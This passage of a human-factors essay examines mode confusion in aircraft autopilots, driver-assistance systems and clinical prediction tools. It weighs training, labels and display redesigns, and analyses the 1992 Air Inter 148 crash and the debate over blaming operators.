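Akimitsu found that the models tended to rate a problem as easier when it contained the irrelevant passage, although they got it wrong more often. A user who relied on those ratings would have checked less when the answers were more likely to be wrong. Stated uncertainty is still useful, particularly where a person can look up the doubtful answers, but it does not replace knowing when the system fails.

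### Which premises survive

The premises about simplicity hold for both written rules and learned components. The premise that learned components follow no guessable rule is true only in a weaker form. A task's difficulty for people, its subject matter and the model's past failures all give some indication of where a language model will go wrong, but none identifies tasks that users can safely stop checking. People judge these systems partly by human standards, though immediate feedback and a less human-like presentation can reduce the resulting mistakes.

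The conclusion is therefore strongest for a general-purpose chatbot that handles varied tasks, changes often and makes errors that people discover late. It is much weaker for a fixed component with one narrow job, such as a scanner that sorts parcels by their labels. A worker who sees every misrouted parcel within the hour may learn that the scanner fails on wet labels, and predict those failures correctly for years.

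## What training, documentation and displays can correct

A worker at a parcel scanner can learn where it fails when every misrouted parcel comes back within the hour. Pilots, drivers, clinicians and chatbot users seldom get corrections that quickly, so they depend on documentation, training and displays. From documentation they can learn that a function exists or what a score refers to, which would be hard to work out alone. Training can give them the habit of asking what the system will do next, and a display can show what it is currently doing.

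| The operator is wrong about | Remedy most likely to help | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| the active mode | a display of the current state | the operator still has to know what the mode will do |
| the existing functions | an entry in the manual, then practice | many people never open the manual |
| who is in control | a display, plus consistent rules for handing over | the driver may still stop watching the road |
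| the running version | a label on each answer | the user still doesn't know how the versions differ |
| the meaning of an output | a short description next to the output | an inaccurate score stays inaccurate |
| the system's abilities | documentation, and practice that includes failures | nobody can list every failure of a learned component |

These remedies also depend on one another. The cockpit of Asiana 214 displayed the word HOLD, but this could help only a pilot who had learned what HOLD meant for the airspeed. Even a pilot who had learned this would have needed the display to know that HOLD was active.

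### Teaching pilots to predict the automation

Flying more hours does not seem to teach pilots why the automation does what it does. Mauro and colleagues described five events in which working automation had surprised a crew, and analysed the explanations of 178 airline pilots. In the easiest event, an aircraft flew through the runway's radio beam and had to come back to it, which can also happen to a pilot flying by hand. For this event, 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. In the hardest, an aircraft missed the altitude limits on a programmed descent because of calculations that the flight computer does not show. Just 21% gave only acceptable explanations, and 61% gave no acceptable explanation. Yet fewer than 5% of the pilots had said they knew little about automation.

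Pilots' general view of the automation predicted their scores, and those who rated the flight management system as more predictable explained the events better. Flight experience, experience with automation and the source of a pilot's automation training did not predict the scores. People who understand a system tend to find it predictable, so better understanding may have produced the higher ratings. The result therefore does not show that instructors should persuade pilots that the system is predictable. The study also tested written explanations, not what pilots would notice or do in flight.

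Mauro and colleagues want training to cover four things about every mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches or misses that target. This would have worked well for HOLD, because pilots would have learned that the mode controls nothing. It would have worked less well for the MD-88's altitude capture, where the trouble came from the pilot selecting another mode before the aircraft reached its target. Training that also explained what happens if the pilot intervenes would cover that case.

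Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, tested training of roughly this kind. They first surveyed 203 pilots of the MD-11, a long-range airliner. Fewer than a quarter thought that their airline's courses adequately covered how to interpret the flight mode annunciator (FMA). The researchers then wrote a computer lesson of one and a half to two hours, based on the rules in the aircraft's software, and had some pilots take it the night before a simulated flight from Portland to Seattle. They stopped the simulator at eight points and asked the pilots to predict what the FMA would show next by arranging sliding strips of words and numbers.

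Pilots who had taken the lesson got 86% of this right, compared with 79% for those who hadn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 27 pilots in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain. On a separate quiz about what the aircraft would do next, the trained pilots scored 77% and the untrained ones 79%. These results are disappointing because pilots had taken the lesson only the night before, and they don't show what pilots would remember at their next yearly check.

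### What drivers believe after training and after practice

Training can also make an operator's behaviour worse. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) described a car's steering assistance to 96 people in a way that set either high or low expectations. They had also modified the car so that the assistance could be more or less capable, so some drivers heard a description that did not match their car. On public roads, drivers with high expectations were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whichever version they drove.

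The drivers then moved to a test track, where they texted or watched videos while the car drove. Halfway through, either the car drifted out of its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly came into view ahead. Expectations made no difference to how fast people responded. Several drivers in all the groups were watching the road but did not brake for the slow vehicle, because they wanted to "see what the car would do". A safety driver sat in the back with a second steering wheel, which may have made waiting feel less risky. After the surprise, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more. The session took about four hours, so the experiment couldn't show whether this caution lasted.

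It is unclear how far experience alone corrects false beliefs. Russell and colleagues describe a 2013 simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, who gave drivers a correct, an idealised or a wrongly pessimistic description of adaptive cruise control. With practice, the false beliefs became more accurate. But AAA, the American motoring association, argues in *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn't Make Perfect* that trial and error is not enough. It lists false beliefs that drivers held about adaptive cruise control, such as that the system reacts to stationary objects in the lane.

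Both can be right, because ordinary driving tests some beliefs and not others. A driver who expects the cruise control to cut out on every bend will discover within a few trips that it doesn't, but one who expects it to stop for a parked car at 75 mph may go for years without encountering that situation. Training time is therefore best spent on beliefs that everyday use doesn't test.

There is too much of this material for anyone to remember. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies of Level 2 systems, cites researchers who make this point and would rather teach drivers that the system can fail and that watching for failures is their job. The experiment with the modified car gives this advice some support, because more drivers kept their hands on the wheel when their expectations were modest, even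 when the car was the more capable one.

Nobody seems to know what share of owners read the manual. Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 3,466 drivers recruited online. Almost three-quarters of those who had bought their car had tried to learn about its adaptive cruise control, mostly by driving with it or consulting the manual. Most people who had borrowed or rented a car had not read about the system in the manual, and few said that anyone had talked to them about it. A renter who doesn't read the manual is unlikely to know about a function described only there.

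The same survey is a reason to distrust studies that ask people how well they understand a system. Buyers of new cars rated their understanding of adaptive cruise control higher than buyers of used cars did, but when Mason and colleagues tested them, both groups had equally moderate, incomplete knowledge. IIHS's *Information on advanced features is less likely to reach used car buyers* reports on a survey of more than 750 owners and finds that buyers of new cars get more information. If so, the extra information may mostly have made them more confident.

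There is little evidence on how long the gains from training last. The Department for Transport notes that many of the studies it reviewed used a single drive or a short exposure, and it calls for research that follows drivers over time.

### Labels for prediction models

Clinicians have to learn what a score refers to from whoever built or tested the model. They can't learn it by watching patients, because a patient's decline after a high score is consistent with several interpretations of the score. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) describes one format for this information, "Model Facts", which summarises how and when to use a model's output, and how and when not to. Sendak and colleagues based the format on the fact boxes that explain a medicine's benefits and risks to patients.

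Mingels describes the kind of mistake that such a label is meant to prevent. Developers built the INFLUENCE tool to estimate the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who had completed curative treatment. Other researchers used it to guide the choice of first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. A line on the label naming the intended patients might have prevented this misuse.

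A label for the original Epic sepsis model could have been just as short. It could have given the model's definition of sepsis, the share of flagged patients who had or developed it, and the share of patients with sepsis who triggered no alert. The last two figures depend on the hospital's patients and the threshold it chose, so each hospital would have to fill in those figures itself and update them whenever it changed the model or the threshold.

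No trial seems to have shown that labels reduce misreading. Mingels says that Model Facts has not been thoroughly tested, and cites a study by Frey and colleagues in which users did not understand the label or its table of performance figures. Mingels's own study interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about what they wanted to know, but did not test what they knew. They looked at three formats describing the same model and liked the first page of Model Facts best, but wanted more detail about the patients in the training data, including how many there were.

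Someone can like a label and still misread it. One clinician could work out what a performance measure meant each time, but couldn't say whether the value was good. Labels are a sensible and inexpensive idea, but little evidence supports them yet. A fair test would randomly show clinicians the same alert with or without a label, then quiz them on what the alert meant.

Some of the AI experts wanted to go further and have the software refuse to give a prediction for patients outside the model's scope. The clinicians disagreed among themselves. One pointed out that some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests and thought that clinicians should make such judgments. Others expected staff to ignore pop-up warnings, as they already ignore many.

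### Naming the behaviour, marking the value, shaking the wrist

Redesigned displays have better evidence than labels, although most of it comes from simulators. Feary and colleagues gave a third group of pilots a new annunciator as well as the lesson. The existing one named the way in which the aircraft was controlling its speed and altitude. With "PITCH" and "IDLE" on display, for example, the aircraft was holding a speed by raising or lowering its nose while the engines idled. But the MD-11 did this in more than three situations, and in two of them it was trying to achieve different things:

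| | Late descent | Descent overspeed |
|---|---|---|
| What has happened | air traffic control kept the aircraft high for too long | the computer planned too steep a path |
| What the automation does | speeds up to get back down to the path quickly | holds its speed and waits for the path to level out |
| Existing annunciator | 355 PITCH, IDLE | 340 PITCH, IDLE |
| New annunciator | 355, LATE DESCENT | 340, DESCENT OVERSPEED |

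On the old display, the two kinds of descent differed only in target speed. A pilot who mistook a late descent for the other kind could be startled when the aircraft accelerated, and might not realise that it was now more likely to miss an altitude limit.

Pilots with the new annunciator and the lesson predicted 91% of the next display correctly, compared with 79% for pilots who had neither. They also identified the aircraft's current behaviour 83% of the time, compared with 60%. Experience does not explain their advantage, because they had the least on the MD-11, averaging 604 hours compared with 1,672 in the group without training. But no group had the new display without the lesson, so the effect of the display by itself is unknown. The prediction task also differed slightly between groups. Pilots with the new display predicted one name for the behaviour, which the researchers counted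 twice, while the others predicted two separate control modes.

In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, Li, Horn and colleagues (2020) tried to put mode information where pilots already look. A Boeing 777 pilot who wants to know whether the automation is controlling the airspeed may have to read the autothrottle mode on the annunciator, remember whether that mode controls speed, do the same for the pitch mode, and then check that the autopilot is on. Their design draws a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading while the automation is controlling it.

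Twenty people with 40 to 11,000 flight hours watched a recorded approach to London Gatwick with each display. The modes changed in ways a pilot would not expect, and participants had to call out every mode change as well as changes in speed and altitude. They caught an average of 4.8 mode changes with the green borders and 3.5 without. However, they were not flying, and they knew that mode changes were part of the test. The experimenters measured whether people noticed that the text had changed, not whether they understood the new mode.

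On Asiana 214, the border around the airspeed should have disappeared when the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and left the autothrottle in HOLD. The crew needed to know that the automation was no longer controlling airspeed, but they might not have noticed the border disappearing. When Sarter and Woods removed the glideslope pointer in their simulator study, some pilots took minutes to notice. Changing the border's colour might be safer than removing it.

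Pilots can feel a vibration wherever they are looking. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested three groups of flight instructors, 21 in all, in a simulator. One group learned of changes in the automation from the displays alone, another from a vibrating device on the wrist, and the third from both. Pilots with displays alone noticed 83% of the changes, while the others noticed nearly all of them. The vibration also shortened response times, usually by about a second, and in one case from five seconds to two.

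| Design | Participants and setting | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| names for the aircraft's behaviour, plus a lesson | MD-11 pilots in a simulator | 79% of the next display predicted | 91% |
| green border around the controlled value | 20 people watching a recorded approach | 3.5 mode changes called out | 4.8 |
| vibration on the wrist | flight instructors in a simulator | 83% of changes noticed | nearly all |

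Pilots sometimes missed the vibration when that arm was busy, for example with the aircraft's controls, and Sarter warned that other cockpit vibrations might mask it. In the Lion Air 610 accident, the captain's control column shook for most of the flight, so a buzz on the wrist might well have gone unnoticed. Habit is probably a bigger problem, because after 500 flights on which nearly every buzz signaled a change they had requested, pilots may give it as little attention as they give the green box on today's annunciators. Restricting the vibration to changes the pilot did not request would help, and the software can identify them.

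The three designs would help different pilots. Among the Boeing 747 pilots who flew past their descent point, a buzz might have helped the seven who apparently never looked at the words "VNAV ALT". The nine who looked but did nothing might have done better with a display that named the aircraft's behaviour.

### Instructions work better than symbols

Displays in cars have done less to clarify who is in control. Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding*, tested 45 versions of a Level 2 car's display in an online questionnaire with 1,080 people who had used such systems. The versions differed in how they showed that cruise control and lane keeping were active. These differences had no significant effect on people's understanding of who was controlling the speed or the steering, and their answers varied widely.

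Only a message about the driver's hands helped. When the display showed a picture of hands on a wheel and the text "Keep hands on steering wheel", 94.4% of people understood that they had to hold the wheel, compared with 87.8% when it showed only the picture and 82.5% when it showed neither.

A likely reason is that the message gives an instruction, whereas the other symbols show that a function is on. A driver who sees a lit steering symbol still has to work out what it means for them, and when both the driver and the software turn the wheel, it may not be clear who is steering. Manufacturers could replace more of their symbols with instructions, such as "You must brake" after the cruise control switches off. However, a questionnaire can't show whether people would obey. The driver in the San Antonio crash had promptly obeyed his car's messages to hold the wheel, but later looked away from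 the road.

Better knowledge may also fail to change what drivers do. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, novice users of driving automation took part in three sessions a week apart. A display showing the automation's limits improved their knowledge of those limits but had little effect on how they drove in risky situations. The Department for Transport found several studies that favoured adding sounds or vibration to visual displays, but in another study, spoken messages from the car did not improve drivers' awareness of the situation.

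### Explanations attached to alerts

Hospitals can also try to correct misunderstandings case by case, by having the software explain each alert. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care units across Australia. They showed the clinicians a prototype, built on data from a Queensland hospital, that predicts up to eight hours ahead whether a patient's early warning score will trigger an alert. The prototype listed the three factors that had contributed most to each prediction next to it.

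The researchers calculated these factors with two standard methods, which did not always agree. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the second method did not list it. Most of the clinicians were not troubled by this, because they would examine the patient whichever explanation they saw and cared more about whether the alert was right. One nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was "not that great". But three clinicians worried that unclear factors could confuse them.

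Every prediction in these scenarios was correct, so they did not test the clinicians' tolerance when the model was wrong. An explanation matters most when the alert is wrong and a strange reason might reveal the error. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations increased people's trust in a model even when that trust was unwarranted. Their own evidence also comes from interviews in which clinicians viewed a prototype on a screen, not from observing what they did on a ward. None of the 14 clinicians had used this type of AI-based tool at work.

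The clinicians expected explanations to be most useful to junior staff and in complicated cases, and less useful once people were familiar with a tool. That seems reasonable for deciding whether to trust an alert, but explanations do little to prevent staff from misreading one. A nurse can learn from a list of factors why the model predicts trouble, but not that the "trouble" is an alert from another scoring system, or that it may be eight hours away. She could understand the explanation perfectly and still mistake a forecast for a diagnosis, so an explanation can't replace a label.

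### Fewer modes, and fewer changes that nobody asked for

These remedies try to change the operator's understanding of the system without changing the system. The alternative is to design a system that is easier to understand. Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino (2021) argue in *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use* that Level 2 systems should be intuitive to everyone, trained or not. A simpler design has an advantage over training because it also helps drivers who haven't been trained, such as someone renting the car for a weekend.

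Tesler removed modes from a text editor and made it faster to use, but an editor's modes were mostly a by-product of how its commands worked. Many of an autopilot's modes exist because pilots need to do different things. The MD-11's software had 289 rules for choosing targets and control modes, partly so that the aircraft could descend along the most efficient path and still meet altitude limits. An autopilot that always descended at the same rate would be much easier to predict, but it would burn more fuel and leave the pilot to meet the altitude limits.

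Mauro and colleagues think designers can't make the automation much simpler, because it has to fly in a complicated environment with little help from the pilot. But how much the pilot should help is itself a design decision. An airline could accept more work for its crews in exchange for fewer modes, though this would bring back some of the fatigue and ordinary slips that automation has reduced.

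Forbidding the system to change modes unasked would keep all the functions and remove many of the surprises. Its cost depends on why the system makes the change:

| Change the system makes unasked | What happens if it may not make it |
|---|---|
| the MD-88's autopilot starts to level off near the set altitude | the pilot has to start levelling off in time, or the aircraft climbs through |
| the MD-11 stops following a descent path that is too steep | the aircraft keeps gaining speed until the pilot acts |
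| Ford's BlueCruise requires hands on the wheel above 80 mph | the car refuses to go faster, or stays hands-free beyond the speed it was built for |
| Claude passes a flagged request to another model | the conversation stops until the user decides what to do |

The first two changes protect the aircraft, and waiting for permission could be worse than the confusion. Only a little time is at stake in the last, so an optional pause is reasonable there. The car falls in between. Mueller and colleagues recommend that driving systems limit themselves to the conditions they were designed for, but a system that is already running can do this only by changing something unasked when those conditions end. To avoid unrequested changes as well, a designer has to keep the car from reaching the limits of those conditions. For example, Ford could limit hands-free mode to speeds at which its cruise control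 responds to stationary cars. Drivers on a 70 mph highway would then have to go slower than the traffic or steer for themselves.

A sensible compromise would let the automation act at once to prevent danger, with a signal that is hard to miss, and have it request confirmation before any other change. But people who get too many requests start agreeing without reading them. Designers would do better to remove pointless changes first and request confirmation only for those that remain. For instance, there was no good reason for the 737 autopilot to drop its selected heading after a jolt of turbulence.

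## When confusion explains an accident

A clearer mode display can prevent a repeat of an accident only if the operator had the mode wrong the first time. To call mode confusion a cause, an investigator needs evidence for four claims:

| Claim | What can support it | Where the evidence runs out |
|---|---|---|
| the system was in a particular mode | data recorders, input logs, the way the vehicle moved | many recorders don't log the mode, or who changed it |
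| the operator believed it was in another mode | voice recordings, interviews | people rarely say aloud what they take for granted, and some die in the accident |
| the action made sense given that belief | manuals, procedures, the operator's stated plan | the same action may fit another belief, or a plain slip |
| a correct belief would probably have changed the outcome | simulator re-runs, calculations of the time left | crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong |

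Mode confusion can pass this test without being the only cause. In 1983 a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 strayed off course and a Soviet fighter shot it down. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) says the aircraft probably strayed partly because the pilots didn't realise that the autopilot had stayed in heading mode instead of changing to navigation mode. If so, a correct belief about the mode would have kept the aircraft on course, but the Soviet decision to shoot was also a cause.

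The operator's belief is usually the hardest of the four to establish. The pilots of Asiana 214 survived and could tell investigators what they had expected the autothrottle to do, but the pilots of Air Inter 148 died in the crash.

### Air Inter 148: one pair of digits, two meanings

On 20 January 1992 an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain at night in cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board, including both pilots. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) sets out what a commission of investigation could reconstruct.

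The approach to the runway sloped down at 5.5%, which the captain correctly converted to an angle of 3.3 degrees when he briefed the co-pilot. The A320's autopilot could descend either at a chosen angle or at a chosen vertical speed. One button switched between these modes, but the pilot set both values with the same knob and read them in the same window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "3.3", and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "33". The letters that showed which mode was active were about a third the size of the digits.

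The two settings produce very different descents. The aircraft was moving over the ground at about 170 knots, or 17,200 feet per minute, so:

descent rate at 3.3 degrees = 17,200 × tan 3.3° ≈ 990 feet per minute

descent angle at 3,300 feet per minute = arctan (3,300 / 17,200) ≈ 11 degrees

(The commission gives the correct rate as about 800 feet per minute, because it assumes the slower speed of a normal approach.) The aircraft started down from 5,000 feet and hit the mountain 58 seconds later, at about 2,620 feet. At 990 feet per minute it would have lost less than 1,000 feet in that time and passed about 1,300 feet above the summit.

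### Working out the mode, and failing to work out the belief

The flight recorders did not store which of the two modes was active, and neither pilot mentioned it on the voice recording. The investigators therefore calculated how the aircraft would have moved in each mode and compared the results with the recorded flight. In angle mode, even the steepest possible setting, 9.9 degrees, would have produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet per minute. The autopilot also begins to ease the nose up before it reaches its target. In the recorded flight this began at about 2,250 feet per minute, as calculated for vertical speed mode, whereas in angle mode it would have begun at 1,965. Switching modes during the last turn or the start of the descent would have jolted the controls, and the recording showed no jolt. The commission concluded that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical speed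 mode throughout.

No calculation of this kind could recover what the captain believed. The commission kept several explanations:

| Explanation | Mode the captain believed was active | Commission's view | Was it mode confusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| he forgot to change the mode, or pressed the wrong button | angle | quite probable | yes |
| he meant to use vertical speed but dialled the "33" he remembered from the briefing | vertical speed | quite probable | no |
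| he pressed the right button and it failed | angle | not very probable | yes, caused by a fault |
| he dialled a normal vertical speed and a fault changed it | vertical speed | not very probable | no |

Pressing the wrong button would have been easy, because an identical one, which switched the altitude display to metres, was right next to the knob.

The match between the briefed angle and the actual descent rate is strong evidence against some other explanations, such as the captain spinning the knob roughly and intending to correct the value later, which could have produced any number. But the match fits equally well whether the captain forgot the mode or dialled a remembered number. The commission estimated that crews fly for some time with an unnoticed mode error about once in 100,000 flying hours, while the fault that changes the dialled value occurs about once in a million. It also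 warned that reports of such events undercount them. These rates favour human error over a fault, but they don't show which human error occurred.

The captain seems somewhat more likely to have forgotten about the mode than to have chosen vertical speed and entered a remembered number. He had briefed the descent as an angle, and Air Inter's procedures required angle mode before the final turn, so using vertical speed would have meant changing the plan without telling the co-pilot. However, this crew skipped many of the required announcements, so the captain's silence is only weak evidence that he kept to the plan. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* presents the forgotten mode as fact, but in the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), the commission concluded only that it could not establish the reason for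 the descent rate with certainty.

### Would knowing the mode have saved the aircraft?

If the captain had forgotten to change the mode, noticing the mistake would probably have saved the aircraft. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, he noticed that the speed was rising and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why. The autopilot needed about seven seconds to stop the descent, so he still had time to stop it. If he had instead dialled a number from memory, he already knew the mode, and only rereading the number would have helped.

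The commission also considered a ground proximity warning, which this aircraft lacked. The first useful alarm would have sounded about 18 seconds before impact. Crews take five or six seconds on average to react, and levelling off would have taken another seven, for a total of about 13. But the commission called it simplistic to apply an average to one crew, because pilots sometimes dismiss an alarm that contradicts what they believe about the situation. At one large airline, crews had continued the approach after 60% of some 300 alarms, though not all of those alarms were genuine.

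Mode confusion could also explain only how the descent began. The vertical speed display was amber for about the last 40 seconds. Nine miles from the beacon, the crew were already about 550 feet too low, but they did not compare their height with the published minimum for that point. They had changed their approach plan late, spoke little to each other, and were busy correcting a turn that had left them to one side of the approach path.

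The uncertainty matters when choosing a remedy. A larger label for the mode might have helped a pilot who had forgotten to change it, but not one who knew the mode and dialled the wrong number. Displaying the vertical speed in full, as "3300", could have helped both.

### Is mode confusion just a label?

Some researchers distrust any explanation that depends on what was in an operator's head. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that terms such as complacency about automation, their main example, replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into measurable parts. They add that nobody can prove explanations based on these terms wrong, and that people stretch the terms to cover situations they were never meant for. They would rather researchers concentrated on what people do than on uncertain, inferred states of mind.

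The worry is that explaining an accident by the crew's confusion can be circular. For example, an investigator might report that a crew missed a dangerous descent because they had lost "situation awareness", their grasp of what was going on, when the only evidence of that loss is that they missed the descent.

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied by defending three such concepts: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They cited many experiments that measure these through people's behaviour, bodily signals and self-ratings. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance, help to predict it, and can be falsified. More recently, *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) tested the relationship between two of these concepts in people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. The measurements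 could have shown no relationship, but situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose.

I find the reply convincing for experiments, where the experimenter can stop the simulator and ask the pilot which mode is active. It helps accident investigators much less, because they can't ask the pilot after a fatal crash, and a result about the average participant doesn't show what one captain believed.

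The objection that "mode confusion" merely relabels error mostly fails if the term is defined as a mismatch between the machine's state and the operator's mental model. That claim is more specific than "the crew made a mistake", and it can be false even when the crew did make one. If the captain at Strasbourg had dialled a number from memory, the same crash could have happened without any mode confusion. Evidence can also count against the claim, as when the driver in the San Antonio BlueCruise crash correctly told police which mode his car had been in.

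Critics who say that mode confusion can't be disproved as an explanation are right when investigators infer the operator's belief from the accident and then use that belief to explain the accident. Investigators need independent evidence, such as a remark or a later action that the supposed belief would explain better than rival explanations would. If either Air Inter pilot had read the active mode aloud, the voice recording might have settled the question.

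People use the term "mode confusion" too broadly, applying it also to distraction and to false beliefs about a system that don't concern its mode, and a strict definition helps only if they follow it.

Dekker and Hollnagel's advice to concentrate on what people do also works fairly well for Strasbourg, where there is much stronger evidence that the height check was missed than for anything the captain believed. But an account limited to the crew's actions would not distinguish forgetting the mode from relying on a remembered number, and these errors may need different remedies.

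### Is an operator who was told at fault?

An operator may be told how a mode works without understanding it, or may understand it but fail to recall it within seconds. Manufacturers and employers overlook these differences when they argue that, even if mode confusion is well established, the operator should have known better because the manual explained the mode.

Both Air Inter pilots had completed the approved A320 course, and the airline's procedures told them when to select angle mode. But they may not have understood the modes well. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993) gives the captain's experience on the A320 as 162 hours and the co-pilot's as 61. The commission cited an estimate that pilots need about 800 hours on such an aircraft to form a clear idea of what they do and don't know about it. Air Inter's crews also rarely flew approaches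 that called for angle mode, so these two probably had little practice with it.

A pilot who fully understands a mode can still fail to think of it in time. In the ten seconds before he started the descent, the captain asked for more flap and changed the heading, and the landing gear came down a few seconds afterwards. The commission noted that people under pressure drop steps that seem less important. Pressing the mode button is easier to forget than turning the knob afterwards, because the button has no visible effect on the flight, while the knob makes the aircraft descend.

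Other crews had trouble at different stages. The pilot flying Asiana 214 had heard about the HOLD exception from an instructor but still got it wrong. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 knew the main step for stopping MCAS but took it late.

To judge whether telling people was enough, investigators can put other operators with the same training into the same situation without warning. If 19 out of 20 select the right mode, the one who doesn't may well have been careless. If eight out of 20 get it wrong, the training or the design is inadequate, and blaming the eight will not fix it. *The ironies of human factors* suggests such results are to be expected because procedures describe work as their writers imagine it, which always differs somewhat from the work people actually do.

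Operators are more at fault for not following an instruction when it is simple and they have plenty of time to follow it. A driver whose car requires them to watch the road, for example, doesn't have to remember an exception within seconds. Even then, the manufacturer may share the fault if it could foresee that many drivers would stop watching. The Key Largo jury divided responsibility between the driver and Tesla. Barshi advises people who supervise automation to maintain "proper paranoia", expecting even a very reliable system to misbehave at any minute. That is good advice, but few people could follow it for years with a system that almost never fails.

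The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas here the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a much older example. By 1947, investigators had blamed pilots for military air crashes, reasoning that the aircraft was flyable, that other pilots flew it successfully and that the necessary information was available in the cockpit. Paul Fitts and Richard Jones then studied how pilots used the instruments and controls, and found systematic reasons why pilots misread or misused them.

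Critics can fairly object that the nearest person sometimes did have control and neglected it. The drunk driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash is still to blame, even though her car's monitoring was also poor. Blaming someone therefore requires evidence about that particular person, but people can act to prevent accidents with less evidence. The Strasbourg commission said its purpose was not to apportion blame, and it made some recommendations to address possible causes that it could not prove. This was reasonable, because a display that makes 3,300 feet per minute look different from 3.3 degrees is worth having whichever mistake the captain made.
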